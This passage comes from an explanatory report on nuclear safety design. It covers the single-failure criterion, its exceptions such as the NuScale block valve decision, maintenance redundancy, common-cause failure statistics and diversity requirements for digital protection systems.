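| 2 of 2 | Does not act | Ignores it | Does not act |
| 2 of 3 | Acts | Ignores it | Does not act |
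| 2 of 4 | Acts | Ignores it | Acts |

A system that needs *k* votes from *n* channels can tolerate *n* − *k* silent channels and *k* − 1 false ones. Two-out-of-four voting therefore tolerates two silent channels and one false one. The last column shows the main reason to add a fourth channel. Criterion 21 requires that taking a channel out of service not reduce redundancy below the required minimum, unless the applicant can show in some other way that the system is reliable enough.

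The arithmetic works only if one occurrence affects one channel. If two channels share a power supply, losing it affects two votes. Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe or otherwise acceptable state when it loses power, which for a reactor shutdown usually means that the channels without power vote to trip. Two such votes would shut down the plant needlessly. If three channels shared a flaw that kept them from voting to trip, the system would not shut down the reactor even when it needed to be shut down.

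### How much a pass is worth

George Apostolakis, a risk analyst on the advisory committee, described the benefit in terms of probabilistic risk assessment. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to defeat a function. A system that meets the criterion has no cut set consisting of a single failure, at least among the events and failures the analyst considered. An engineer who assumes each component fails in turn is likely to notice when two supposedly separate pumps depend on the same cooling valve, even without data on how often valves fail.

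But a pass gives little information about how reliable the system is. Suppose a system has two trains that fail independently. If each train fails once in every ten times the plant needs it, both fail together once in a hundred times. If each fails once in a thousand times, both fail together once in a million. Both designs pass, although the second is 10,000 times more reliable. A single train that fails once in a thousand times does not pass, even though it is ten times more reliable than the weaker pair.

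Meeting the criterion also doesn't show that a plant can withstand a combination of unrelated failures. Stephen Rosen, another committee member, objected that serious events in any industry almost always involve several things going wrong. The criterion ensures that at least two things must go wrong after the initiating event, but it doesn't limit how likely that is. In a system with two trains, the margin shrinks whenever one is out for repair.

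## Which failures does the criterion leave out?

Appendix A refers to the failure of "any" component, but NRC staff have never applied it that literally. They described their practice in a 1977 paper, SECY-77-439, which still shapes disputes over exceptions. *Application of the Single Failure Criterion to NuScale Power LLC's Inadvertent Actuation* (Doane, 2019), a later paper from the agency's top staff official, quotes the 1977 paper's main limit, which is that the analysis should focus on components with "a credible chance of failure". Nearly every exception to the criterion rests on a judgment that something is improbable, although the criterion itself contains no probabilities.

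### Pipes, seals and locked valves

SECY-77-439 counts a failure as active if a part does not move when it must, or moves without a command. A passive failure is a leak or break in the piping, or a mechanical fault that disturbs the flow. Appendix A did not settle how to treat passive failures in fluid equipment, so the staff relied on their experience reviewing license applications since 1969. They judged most such failures too unlikely to assume in addition to the accident.

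Failure rates give this some support. Taylor cites IAEA figures of 1 to 10 failures per billion hours for passive components and 3 to 30 per million hours for active ones. Over a year, a passive component therefore has at most about a 0.009% chance of failing, while an active one has roughly a 3% to 23% chance.

The exclusion of passive failures is less complete later in an accident. After a large pipe break, the emergency pumps first draw water from a tank. When the tank runs low, they recirculate water that has collected at the bottom of the containment, perhaps for months. For this later phase, the staff assume either one active failure or one passive failure, such as a leaking pump seal. The European Utility Requirements, a specification that European power companies wrote for new reactors, similarly treat a leak as not credible during the first 24 hours after the accident begins.

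Even with passive failures left out, a broken pipe can start the accident in the analysis, but the analyst usually need not assume that a second pipe breaks in the train that responds. Criterion 4 in NRC's *10 CFR 50 App A* also lets a designer ignore the whipping of the broken pipe and the force of its water jet if approved analyses show that a rupture is extremely unlikely. The emergency pumps must still be able to cool the core after such a break.

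Operators can also make an active component count as passive. A motor-driven valve that must stay open could close by mistake and block a train, so the operator may disconnect its power. According to NRC's *Item B 8 Locking Out ECCS Power Operated Valves*, the valve is then equivalent to a purely manual one, provided no single failure can both restore the power and move the valve. Westinghouse had proposed leaving mistaken movements caused by the control circuits out of the design basis, arguing that they were very improbable, but the staff rejected its probability estimates. Disconnecting the power gives better protection against mistaken movements, but operators must reconnect it if they later need to move the valve.

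### The reactor vessel

The largest exclusion is the reactor vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core. US emergency cooling rules cover breaks up to the size of the largest coolant pipe but not a rupture of the vessel. If the vessel split open below the core, the water might run out faster than the pumps could replace it, and a second train of pumps might not help. A designer cannot practically install a spare vessel either.

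Regulators therefore rely on prevention. The manufacturer must use tough steel with large margins, and the owner must inspect the welds and limit the pressure when the vessel is cold. Because neutrons from the core make steel more brittle, many plants also keep samples of the steel inside the vessel and send them to laboratories for testing over the years. The exclusion seems defensible because the alternatives are poor, but it leaves the plant heavily dependent on the first level of defense in depth.

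The IAEA standard allows exemptions for passive components in general, under two conditions that Basic and Vrbanic quote. The designer must show with high confidence that the component is very unlikely to fail, and that the accident under analysis would not affect its function. The second condition matters because a pipe with an excellent record in normal service may fail when hit by a jet of steam from a broken pipe nearby. China's rules also require the justification to consider how long the plant will need the component after the accident.

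### Check valves

A check valve has no motor and needs no signal, but it must move to work. SECY-77-439 classed a check valve's failure to move as passive, while the American Nuclear Society's 1981 fluid-systems standard classed it as active. IAEA experts found that check valves tested about once a year have failure rates closer to those of active components.

The disagreement mattered most for passive plants, because their gravity-fed water might not free a stuck valve. In 1994 the staff proposed to treat check valves in passive safety systems as active. A designer could avoid this by showing, with test or operating data from similar valves in similar conditions, that the probability of failure was about 1 in 10,000 per year or less. That is close to the upper end of the IAEA range for passive components.

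The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which represented the utilities in these talks, objected that well-designed check valves would be extremely reliable and that probabilistic risk assessment would identify the ones that mattered. But Taylor pointed out that EPRI had earlier endorsed the ANS standard, which classified the valves as active. The commissioners approved the staff's position that June.

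One likely exemption was the check valve on an accumulator tank. As the reactor's pressure falls, the tank's pressure eventually pushes hard on the valve. Existing plants kept the old treatment for most of their check valves, so two identical valves can fall into different categories because one has a pump behind it and the other has only a pool of water. This is sensible engineering, but "passive" here mostly means that regulators trust a component and no longer describes how it works.

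### The NuScale valve

NuScale Power, an American company, tested how far that trust extended when it applied at the end of 2016 for approval of a small passive reactor. Its emergency cooling system has five main valves on the reactor vessel. When they open, steam escapes into the surrounding containment vessel, condenses there and flows back to the core as water. The valves must not open too early, while the reactor is still at high pressure, because it would lose coolant quickly.

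Water pressure in a small control chamber keeps each main valve shut. To open the valve, the system vents the chamber through two smaller valves in a row:

- The trip valve needs battery power to stay closed. It opens when the system calls for cooling, or when the power fails.
- The inadvertent actuation block valve is normally open. If the trip valve opens while the reactor is at high pressure, the block valve snaps shut and stops the venting. When the pressure has fallen far enough, it reopens and lets the main valve open.

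NuScale's battery power was not safety-related, so the accident analysis had to assume it was lost. All the trip valves would then open, and only the block valves would keep the main valves shut. In the most demanding case, one main valve opens by mistake at high pressure, and the block valves on the other four must close at once. NuScale's analysis assumed that all four block valves closed.

If one didn't, two main valves would open. NRC staff calculated that the fuel might then exceed its thermal limits and that peak containment pressure would rise. NuScale replied that there would be no core damage, but its risk assessment defined core damage as cladding hotter than 2,200°F. NuScale classed a mistaken opening as an event to expect during a plant's life, and the rules require a margin against any fuel damage in such events.

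In a December 2018 letter to the commissioners, NuScale argued that the closing of the block valve should count as passive, as it does for a check valve. It said SECY-77-439 required only a qualitative comparison with other valves, not reliability data. It also argued that the 1994 policy on check valves did not apply, because that policy concerned valves with little pressure behind them and the block valve would have a great deal.

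Doane accepted that the 1994 policy did not directly apply but rejected the comparison with a check valve. The block valve contains a spring that pushes strongly against the reactor's pressure. It has to close quickly and seal on the first attempt, possibly while hot water containing boron flashes into steam around it. No plant had ever used one, and NuScale had done only limited testing.

NuScale also cited precedents, including a 2016 NRC appeal panel's decision about safety valves at the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois. The panel had decided that if those valves failed to close again after discharging water, the failure was passive. But the panel had extensive test results and operating experience, which NuScale lacked. The staff also did not accept compliance with quality and engineering codes as sufficient evidence. Emergency pumps have to meet such codes too, so the same argument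 would remove the need for a second pump.

The staff seem to have had the better argument on the evidence. NuScale had a fair point about the policy, though, since the NRC had been calling some moving valves passive for four decades. Doane conceded an "apparent conflict" in the guidance and put three options to the commissioners:

1. Consider the whole scenario. NuScale might show that its battery power was so reliable that the block valves would rarely have to close.
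2. Apply the criterion. NuScale could redo its analysis with a failed block valve, change the design, or request a formal exemption.
3. Grant the exception NuScale wanted.

She recommended pursuing the first two. The third would be quickest, but it would depart from the practice of basing exceptions on tests and operating experience. Many of the staff involved also thought it would weaken defense in depth. But NuScale's risk assessment indicated that the design would still meet the agency's goals for the frequency of core damage and large releases.

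The commissioners chose the exception in a decision that NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2019 Commission Papers* dates to July 2, 2019. They told the staff to review the accident analyses without assuming that a block valve fails to close, which they considered consistent with the agency's safety goals. They also told the staff more broadly to use risk information where strict application of rules such as the single-failure criterion is not needed for adequate protection of the public.

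A year later, the NRC's expert advisory committee supported completing the design review and found reasonable assurance of safety. But it also asked to review the qualification of the emergency cooling valves, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC nears completion of NuScale SMR design review*. So the commissioners had granted the exception before the advisers had finished reviewing the evidence on how the valves would perform.

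### When one train is under repair

Maintenance is a more ordinary exception. If a plant has two trains and technicians take one apart, a single failure in the other leaves no working train. US practice permits this during the allowed outage time, the period (commonly 72 hours) operators have for repairs before they must begin shutting down the reactor.

Regulators originally set these time limits by engineering judgment. Since the mid-1980s, the NRC has also approved changes based partly on probabilistic risk assessment. Allowing some time for repairs makes sense because shutting down has its own risks and the reactor still needs cooling afterwards. Finnish rules require plant owners to check for failures that are safer to repair in the plant's current operating state than after changing it.

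Some countries require enough equipment to cover a failure that happens while another component is out of service. In Finnish terminology, N is the number of trains a system needs to do its job. The system meets N+1 if it can do that job after any single component fails. It meets N+2 if it can still do so while another component is out for repair or maintenance.

The table applies both tests to four common layouts. "4 × 50%" means four trains that can each supply half the cooling required.

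| Layout | Trains needed | Left after one failure | Left after one failure, with another train under repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100% | 1 | 1: enough | 0: not enough |
| 3 × 50% | 2 | 2: enough | 1: not enough |
| 3 × 100% | 1 | 2: enough | 1: enough |
| 4 × 50% | 2 | 3: enough | 2: enough |

The first row is the typical American arrangement, and the last is common in European designs. The accident itself can reduce this margin. If the water from one train runs out through the broken pipe, a 4 × 50% plant with a second train failed and a third under repair has only half the cooling it needs. In a 4 × 100% plant, the one remaining train would provide enough.

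The effect on reliability is larger than the short repair times suggest. Suppose each train fails independently once in every hundred times the plant needs it:

| Layout | Cooling fails with all trains in service | Cooling fails with one train under repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 × 50% | about 1 in 250,000 | about 1 in 3,400 |

Suppose each train is out of service for 72 hours once a year, never at the same time as another. The two-train plant then has only one train available for 144 hours a year, or 1.6% of the time. Its average chance of losing cooling in an accident rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,800, and more than 60% of that chance comes from those six days. For the four-train plant, the yearly average is about 1 in 73,000. In practice, the gap between the plants is probably smaller, because identical trains can fail from a shared cause.

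Extra trains also let the owner make long repairs without reducing power or shutting down. Basic and Vrbanic, drawing on an old IAEA guide, describe the choice as partly economic, because the cost of the additional equipment has to be weighed against the value of the electricity the plant would otherwise lose.

### How national rules differ

Basic and Vrbanic compared the rules of several countries. The table simplifies what they found in 2015.

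| Country | Passive failures | Equipment out for repair |
|---|---|---|
| United States | In fluid systems, mostly assumed only in long-term cooling | No further failure assumed during the allowed outage time |
| Japan | Assumed only in the long term, and not if staff could fix the fault in time | Probably similar to US practice |
| Canada | Included, with justified exemptions | One failure on top of the worst permitted outage, with exceptions |
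| China | Included, unless the component is of extremely high quality and the accident would not affect it | One failure on top of the worst permitted outage |
| United Kingdom | One random failure anywhere in the safety systems | One failure on top of the worst normally permitted outage |
| Finland | Any single component designed for the function | N+2 for removing decay heat, N+1 for some other functions |

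Basic and Vrbanic inferred the Japanese entry on repairs from the American origins of Japanese plant designs. They had access only to documents in English.

Finland has the most demanding rule for decay heat. The main systems must together meet N+2 and be able to run for 72 hours without outside supplies. For more frequent types of accident, the plant also needs a system that removes the heat by a different method and meets N+1.

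The British, Chinese and Canadian wording sounds nearly as strict, but its effect depends on which outages the operating limits permit. A two-train plant could comply by permitting no outage of either train while the function might be needed, which would be difficult in practice, or it could seek an exception. Canada lists exceptions it may accept during testing and maintenance, including for functions that a second, fully independent system can perform and for work that can be finished before the plant would need the function, such as work on the cooling of a used-fuel pool, which heats up slowly.

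Canadian applicants who request an exception to the single-failure criterion must support it with a reliability argument. Basic and Vrbanic objected that the rules set no numerical limit on the increase in risk, and that reliability alone is a poor guide because some systems matter much more than others. They recommended keeping the criterion and adding numerical risk targets for exceptions.

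## How are safety layers kept independent?

Spare trains add much less protection when one problem can stop them all. Two identical pumps may stand in the same building, draw from the same river and depend on the same mechanics. Engineers call the failure of several components from a shared cause a common-cause failure. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022), a data report for the US regulator, explains that such a failure also needs a coupling mechanism, something that exposes several components to the same cause. If a mechanic packs the bearings of two pumps with the wrong grease, the grease is the cause, and the coupling mechanism is that the same mechanic serviced both pumps.

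Nobody can list in advance every cause that could disable several redundant sets of safety equipment, called trains, at once. Rules on independence therefore mostly limit what the trains share, by requiring that they be kept apart and that each have its own supplies.

### Distance and fire barriers

US separation rules are most exact about fire. Appendix R of the NRC's main rulebook, which followed a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, covers plants that received operating licenses before 1979. A fire must leave at least one train able to bring the plant to hot shutdown, in which the chain reaction has stopped but the cooling water is still hot. If cables or equipment from both trains lie in the same fire area outside the containment, the owner can protect them in one of these ways:

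| Separation between trains | Other protection required |
|---|---|
| A barrier that resists fire for three hours | None |
| More than 20 feet (6 meters) horizontally, with nothing combustible in between | Fire detectors and automatic suppression, such as sprinklers |
| A one-hour fire barrier around one train | Fire detectors and automatic suppression |

Distance alone doesn't satisfy the rule, because hot gas can collect under a ceiling and damage cables well away from the flames.

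Some rooms cannot meet any of these conditions. The main control room contains the controls for both trains, and their cables often run through a single room below it. For each of these rooms, the owner must provide another way to shut down the reactor without relying on that room, typically from a control panel elsewhere in the plant.

Separation that protects against one hazard may do little against another. Two pumps 25 feet apart on the same basement floor might comply with the fire rule, yet a burst pipe could flood both. Designers therefore often put trains in separate rooms with watertight doors, or on opposite sides of the reactor. The EPR, a large European reactor, has four trains, each in its own building.

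### Separate supplies and signals

Each train has its own power and cooling water, because two pumps that share an electrical panel can both fail if the panel does, however far apart they are. Many plants also have cross-connections, which let operators feed one train from the other's supplies in an emergency. These connections can also let a failure spread between trains. For example, an open valve between two cooling loops could let a leak in one drain both, so operators normally keep the connections closed.

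Some signals have to leave a safety train, such as those sent to the plant's ordinary computer. An isolation device lets the signal out but stops a short circuit or high voltage on the other side from affecting the train. Optical fiber does this well because it carries light and no electric current.

Under General Design Criterion 22, the effects of natural events, maintenance, testing and accident conditions on the protection system's redundant channels must not stop the system from protecting the plant, unless the applicant can justify the design on some other defined basis. The criterion also calls for diversity "to the extent practical".

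Criterion 24 limits connections between the protection system and the ordinary controls. Suppose one pressure sensor feeds both, and it sticks at a high reading while the real pressure is normal. The ordinary controller responds by lowering the pressure. The protection system must soon detect low pressure, but the channel with the stuck sensor still shows high pressure. A single fault has caused the low pressure and disabled one of the channels that should detect it.

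In this case, the IEEE standards for protection systems require the other channels to provide protection even if one more fails at random. A system with two-out-of-three voting would then have only one working channel, which is too few. Plants that share sensors in this way therefore have another reason to install a fourth channel, since two-out-of-four voting would still have the two it needs.

### Independence between levels of defense

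All these measures separate trains or channels that do the same job. A plant can have two well-separated emergency cooling trains and still have levels of defense that depend on each other. Suppose the valve that vents the containment in a severe accident runs on train A's battery. If the emergency pumps fail because the plant loses its batteries, the vent valve fails too, just when operators need it.

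The IAEA's 2016 standard requires equipment for accidents beyond the design basis, especially accidents with melted fuel, to be independent of the ordinary safety systems as far as practicable. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) takes a similar position. One of its objectives for new reactors, which WENRA (2013) presented to an IAEA meeting, is more effective independence between all levels of defense, in particular through diversity. WENRA's *Safety of new NPP designs* (2013) also treats independence between levels separately from events with multiple failures, so a designer can't satisfy one requirement just by meeting the other.

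Some sharing between levels is unavoidable. A reactor has one core and usually one containment building, which serves several levels of defense. An earthquake shakes everything on the site. Most of the plant's cooling systems may release their heat into the same river or sea, and the same company hires and trains the people who handle both normal operation and accidents. Designers can make shared structures stronger, but they cannot give each level its own site and staff.

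Independence between levels is also harder to check than independence between trains, because the levels as a whole have no pass-or-fail test like the single-failure criterion.

### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to estimate the effect of a shared cause is the beta-factor model. Let *q* be the probability that a train fails when the plant needs it. Let β (beta) be the share of those failures that come from a cause that stops every train. Shared failures then have a probability of β*q*, and each train's own failures have a probability of (1 − β)*q*. Two trains fail together if each has a failure of its own or if a shared cause stops both, so the probability is about:

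((1 − β)*q*)² + β*q*

Suppose each train fails once in a hundred times, and 5% of its failures are shared. The trains' own failures coincide with a probability of 0.0095 × 0.0095, or about 0.00009. Shared failures add 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.0005. The total is about 0.0006, six times the figure for independent trains. For more trains, the first term is raised to a higher power, but the second stays the same:

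| Trains, each able to do the whole job | Probability that all fail, if independent | Probability that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.0005 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.0005 |

If all failures were independent, adding a third train would make total failure a hundred times less likely. When 5% of failures are shared, a third train lowers the probability of total failure by only about 15%. Keeping two trains and halving the share to 2.5% lowers it by about 40%. If an owner can halve the share by changing how staff maintain the pumps, that may be a much better use of money than another train.

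Shared failures matter relatively more when trains are more reliable. If each of two trains fails once in a thousand times, and 5% of those failures disable both, the chance that both fail rises from one in a million to about 50 in a million. More reliable trains still make the plant safer, but an analyst who assumes independence will underestimate the chance that both fail by a larger factor.

The model understates the benefit of third and fourth trains, because in it a shared cause always stops every train. Real causes often leave some working. For groups of three US diesel generators, Ma and Kvarfordt estimate that when a shared cause keeps two from starting, it also stops the third about 37% of the time. With that figure, the probability that all three trains in the example fail drops from 0.0005 to about 0.0002. The third train then adds considerably more protection than in the simple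 model, but still far less than an independent train would.

### How often equipment fails together

Ma and Kvarfordt used records from US plants for 2006 to 2020 to estimate how often a failure affects both components of a pair. The right-hand column below shows the results of applying the beta-factor formula to some of their estimates, assuming that each component fails one time in a hundred. Real failure rates differ, so the column is useful only for comparing the effect of sharing.

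| Equipment and type of failure | Share of failures affecting both | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pair, for comparison | 0% | 0.0001 |
| Diesel generators that do not start | 0.8% | 0.00018 |
| Motor-driven pumps that do not start | 1.1% | 0.00021 |
| Diesel generators that stop while running | 1.4% | 0.00024 |
| Motor-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps that do not start | 3.7% | 0.00046 |
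| Clogged strainers in service-water systems | 7% | 0.0008 |
| Clogged screens at the water intake | 15% | 0.0015 |

The 5% in the earlier example is therefore too high for diesel generators and most pumps, but too low for equipment that filters water from a river or the sea, where weeds or ice are likely to reach neighboring screens at about the same time.

Many of these estimates rest on little evidence. Records of diesel generators failing to start contain about 153 independent failures and one common-cause event. The 90% range for the common-cause share of failures is about 0.1% to 2.2%. The estimate also depends on a starting assumption drawn from all kinds of components, whose average common-cause share was about 2% in 1997–2015, down from 4% in 1991–2005.

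US plants reported about 33 common-cause events a year in 1997–2001 and about three a year in 2017–2020. Events in which every component of a group failed fell from five a year to one every two years. Several reactors closed during this time, but far too few to explain a tenfold drop, so plants have probably become better at preventing these failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors, and More* that having fewer events to analyze will make estimates more difficult, and that analysts may need a new method.

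The chance that a failure affects both pumps in a pair depends on its cause. When a motor-driven pump does not start, the chance that its partner has the same problem is about 1.1% on average, but about 3.5% if the cause is environmental. An inspector who wants to know whether the second pump would have worked should first find out why the first one failed.

Since common-cause failures are rare in any one country, several countries pool their records in the International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange. *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project* (Chatri, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,197 events. Each event affected a "group", which is a set of similar components doing the same job at one plant, such as its emergency diesel generators. Most events involved only partial damage, but in 173 every component in the group failed. The table below divides the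 years of observation by the number of complete failures.

| Component | Complete failures | Years of observation, all groups | Average time between complete failures in one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | 36 | 7,259 | 200 years |
| Safety and relief valves | 22 | 17,437 | 800 years |
| Centrifugal pumps | 48 | 40,242 | 840 years |
| Check valves | 15 | 25,048 | 1,700 years |
| Circuit breakers | 7 | 26,467 | 3,800 years |

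The participating countries operate 202 reactors. If each had one group of diesel generators and the average of once in 200 years still held, all the generators in some group would fail together about once a year. The current rate is probably lower, since reported events have declined since 2000.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Workshop on the Collection and Analysis of Emergency Diesel Generator Common-Cause Failures* (2017) examined events in which every exposed generator was impaired, even if some could still run. Chatri and colleagues counted 143 such events.

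### Design flaws and shared mistakes

Diesel generators show where shared failures come from. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Lessons Learnt from Common-Cause Failure of Emergency Diesel Generators in Nuclear Power Plants* (2018) covers 224 events from 1977 to 2012. Errors in design, manufacture or construction caused 44% of them. At one plant, all three generators were too weak to carry the full emergency load, and the owner had to replace them. In another case, a flaw in a cooling valve led to repairs or design changes at 12 reactors.

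Design errors caused the most events, but only 5 of those 98 disabled a whole group, compared with 11 of the 57 events caused by staff actions or faulty procedures. A design flaw may wear out generators at different rates, whereas a mechanic following a bad procedure can disable all of them in the same week.

Staff found most of the problems during maintenance or tests, before the generators were needed in an emergency. That is reassuring about the testing, but some generators may have been unable to run for weeks before staff found the problem.

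Chatri and colleagues similarly conclude that, for equipment in general, human actions in design or operation cause more complete failures than manufacturing faults do. Components in a group usually share a maintenance procedure, and often the same people carry it out. Assigning different people to each train can be an effective defense, and it costs much less than a new building. Plants can also service the trains on different days, which gives staff a chance to notice a mistake on one before they repeat it on the next.

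### What the analysis can miss

An analyst can use drawings and plant inspections to find a shared cable, pipe or room, but drawings are less helpful for finding a shared wrong assumption. The three weak diesel generators could have stood in separate buildings with separate fuel tanks and passed every check of their separation. Two pumps on opposite sides of a site can both flood if the designer underestimated how high the water could rise.

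Common-cause data can make up for some of this, because β includes the effect of past mistakes nobody foresaw. But β is an average over equipment that has already failed, and a new design may have new weaknesses. Digital control equipment is an extreme case, with only ten events in the international database.

The usual data are also a rather poor fit for failures that spread widely. Analysts normally estimate β for similar components at one reactor, yet 50 of the 224 diesel events affected more than one reactor. The international database has begun to collect failures that affect different types of component, but it holds only nine so far, mostly involving electrical power, diesel generators or pipes that connect systems. Ma and colleagues note that the US database records events separately for each reactor, and that the laboratory responsible for it plans a limited study of failures across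 a whole site. They report a concern that the existing figures would overstate the risk of failures shared between reactors, because equipment at different reactors is probably less closely linked. That seems plausible for a maintenance error but less so for a flood.

Independence can also erode after a plant opens. The international project has studied 53 common-cause events that arose from plant modifications. Under the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), an owner who uses risk estimates to justify a license change must also show that the change is consistent with defense in depth. This safeguard is sensible because a small calculated increase in risk means little if the calculation omits a dependency that the change creates.

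Testing at a single plant cannot establish whether its safety trains are independent. In the example with 5% shared failures, a common cause stops both trains once in 2,000 attempts, so a plant that tested both together every month would see this happen about once every 167 years.

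## Can diversity protect against shared software faults?

Many nuclear plants are replacing the analog electronics in their protection systems with computers, which can check themselves for faults and are often more reliable. But the computers in redundant trains usually run identical software, so a mistake in that software can make every train fail, even if the trains are far apart and have separate power supplies.

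### One fault in every copy

According to NRC's *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls*, a digital system can fail when some combination of inputs and internal conditions triggers a fault that was in its logic from the start. Four pumps of the same model rarely break in the same minute because they wear at different rates, but software doesn't wear out, and four copies of a program respond identically to identical inputs.

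In an accident, the copies of the software receive nearly the same inputs because their sensors all measure the same reactor. If the software miscalculates when pressure falls faster than its designers expected, none of the four channels sends a signal, and the two-out-of-four vote fails. If this fault appears once in 10,000 demands, the vote also fails once in 10,000 demands, so the extra computers provide no protection against it.

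Engineers worried less about shared failures in analog equipment. Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994) explains that they could usually assume these failures came from slow processes such as corrosion, so staff had some chance of finding the first failure before the others followed.

Digital systems also tend to combine functions that used to have separate equipment, so one fault may disable both reactor shutdown and emergency cooling. A fault can also start equipment needlessly. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (Branch Technical Position 7-19, 2024) warns that a partial start may be worse than none. If one cooling train starts and the display falsely indicates a full start, operators may take longer to find the problem than if nothing had started.

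### The four-part policy of 1993

The NRC first received applications for digital protection systems in the 1970s. By the early 1990s several new reactor designs relied on them, and in April 1993 the staff proposed a policy in a paper called SECY-93-087. The commissioners approved a revised version that July. As NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* sets out, it has four parts:

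1. The applicant must assess the system's defense in depth and diversity, and show that the design deals adequately with common failures.
2. For every event in the plant's accident analysis, the applicant must analyze each postulated common failure with best-estimate methods and show that the design has enough diversity.
3. If a common failure could disable a safety function, the plant must have a diverse means of performing that function or a different one that compensates. The applicant must document why the same fault is unlikely to disable both.
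4. The main control room must have displays and controls that are independent of the safety computers and different from them, so that operators can start critical safety functions by hand.

The commissioners' revisions made the policy easier to meet. The commissioners allowed best-estimate analysis because they regarded these failures as beyond the design basis. They also dropped the staff's demand that the manual controls be safety grade, and turned detailed instructions, such as a call for hardwired controls, into general guidance.

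The single-failure criterion does not cover software failures that are classified as beyond the design basis. A protection system with the same flawed program in all four channels can therefore meet the criterion, and the NRC relies on its separate diversity policy to catch the problem. The classification is a little awkward because the agency's glossary describes events beyond the design basis as ones judged too unlikely to consider fully in the design, yet the agency acknowledges in its 2024 guidance that traditional methods cannot predict how likely these software failures are. The practical case for the classification is stronger. Under the usual design-basis rules, the backup would probably have to be a second safety-related system built on different technology, which would be very expensive.

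### Six types of diversity

Preckshot, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, wrote the NRC's method for the assessment. The analyst divides the protection system into blocks, such as a computer or a data network. A block is the smallest part whose internal failures can credibly be assumed not to spread. The analyst then assumes that a block and all its identical copies fail, and checks whether the remaining blocks can protect the plant. This avoids listing every possible software error, which Preckshot considered impossible in any reasonable time.

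The result depends on which blocks count as different. Preckshot distinguished six types of diversity:

| Type | What differs | Why it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Human | The people who design, install or maintain the equipment | Different people can make the same mistake |
| Design | The approach to the problem | Different designs may share elements |
| Software | The programs, written by separate teams for the same safety goal | Teams may misunderstand the same point |
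| Functional | The physical action, such as inserting control rods or injecting boron | The second action may be slower or weaker |
| Signal | The quantity measured, such as neutron levels or reactor pressure | Both signals may pass through the same program |
| Equipment | The hardware | Different brands may contain the same chips |

The last problem can be hard to see from outside. Preckshot warned that, in the most extreme cases, two suppliers may sell the same circuit board from one manufacturer under different labels.

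These types of diversity are difficult to add up. A 2010 report by Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) offers strategies for combining them and a way to measure how much diversity a system has. But the NRC tells its reviewers that nobody has benchmarked the measurement, so an applicant can't rely on the score alone.

### What an applicant must show

Under the 2024 guidance, how detailed an assessment must be depends on the importance of the system. Software that shuts down the reactor needs a detailed assessment, while software that runs a chiller for the control room needs a less detailed one, because operators have other ways to control the temperature and can shut down the plant if necessary.

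An applicant can remove a common failure from consideration by building diversity into the digital system. Each diverse portion must be able to perform the safety function alone. The portions may not share power supplies, memory or communications whose failure could defeat the function, or maintenance tools that could damage both.

Another way is to test the system so thoroughly that no fault could remain. The tests must cover every combination and sequence of inputs, and every path through the program. This may be feasible for a device with ten on-off inputs and no memory, which has only 1,024 combinations. A program that reads four sensors, each with 4,096 possible values, has about 280 trillion combinations. At a million tests a second, testing them all would take almost nine years, even ignoring the order in which the values arrive.

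Most complex systems therefore need another form of protection, commonly a backup. The applicant can use equipment already in the plant, install a new diverse system, or rely on operators. Many plants have separate equipment for events in which the normal system fails to shut down the reactor, and the applicant can use it as the backup if faults in the new software could not affect it. The backup doesn't have to be safety-related, but it must be good enough to work in the conditions of the event. If operators are the backup, their switches should connect downstream of the computers so that a failed computer cannot block their commands.

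The applicant then calculates what happens in each event if the software fails. A best-estimate analysis can start from realistic power levels, temperatures and pressures, and can assume that equipment unaffected by the software fault works. The limits are also easier to meet than the usual design-basis ones. For an event expected during the plant's life, such as a loss of grid power, the release must not exceed 10% of the dose guideline and the coolant boundary must stay intact. For a rarer accident, the release may reach the full guideline, but the containment must stay intact.

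Suppose a small pipe breaks and the software fails to start the emergency pumps. If a realistic calculation shows that the fuel would stay covered for 40 minutes, and operators can reliably start the pumps within ten, manual switches may be an adequate backup. A large pipe break leaves far less time, so the plant might need an automatic backup. However, the guidance lets an applicant argue that operators would detect a leak and act before the pipe broke completely. This is a considerable concession, because the ordinary analysis of emergency cooling assumes that the pipe breaks without warning.

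The applicant must analyze needless starts as well, but can treat each as the beginning of an event, with no other accident under way.

### The risk-informed option

The 1993 policy required a diverse backup whenever a common failure could disable a safety function, even if that failure added little to the plant's risk. Dorman (2022) asked the commissioners for more flexibility in staff paper SECY-22-0076, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. They agreed in May 2023, and Veil (2023) sent the staff the new wording that July in *Revision of Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*.

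An applicant may now avoid the backup by showing that the failure would not add significant risk. The simplest method is to assume that the software always fails when the plant needs it, then use the probabilistic risk assessment to calculate how much the risk rises. The increase is insignificant if the yearly chance of core damage rises by less than one in a million and the yearly chance of a large early release rises by less than one in ten million. The applicant must also satisfy the agency's general principles for using risk information, including adequate defense in depth and safety margins.

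For example, suppose the software responds to an event that happens once in 10,000 years, and other equipment would prevent core damage in all but one of every 200 such events. A software failure would then add at most one in two million to the yearly chance of core damage, which is under the limit. If the event happened once in 100 years, the added chance would be 50 times the limit. The applicant would then have to provide a backup or show that other measures were adequate.

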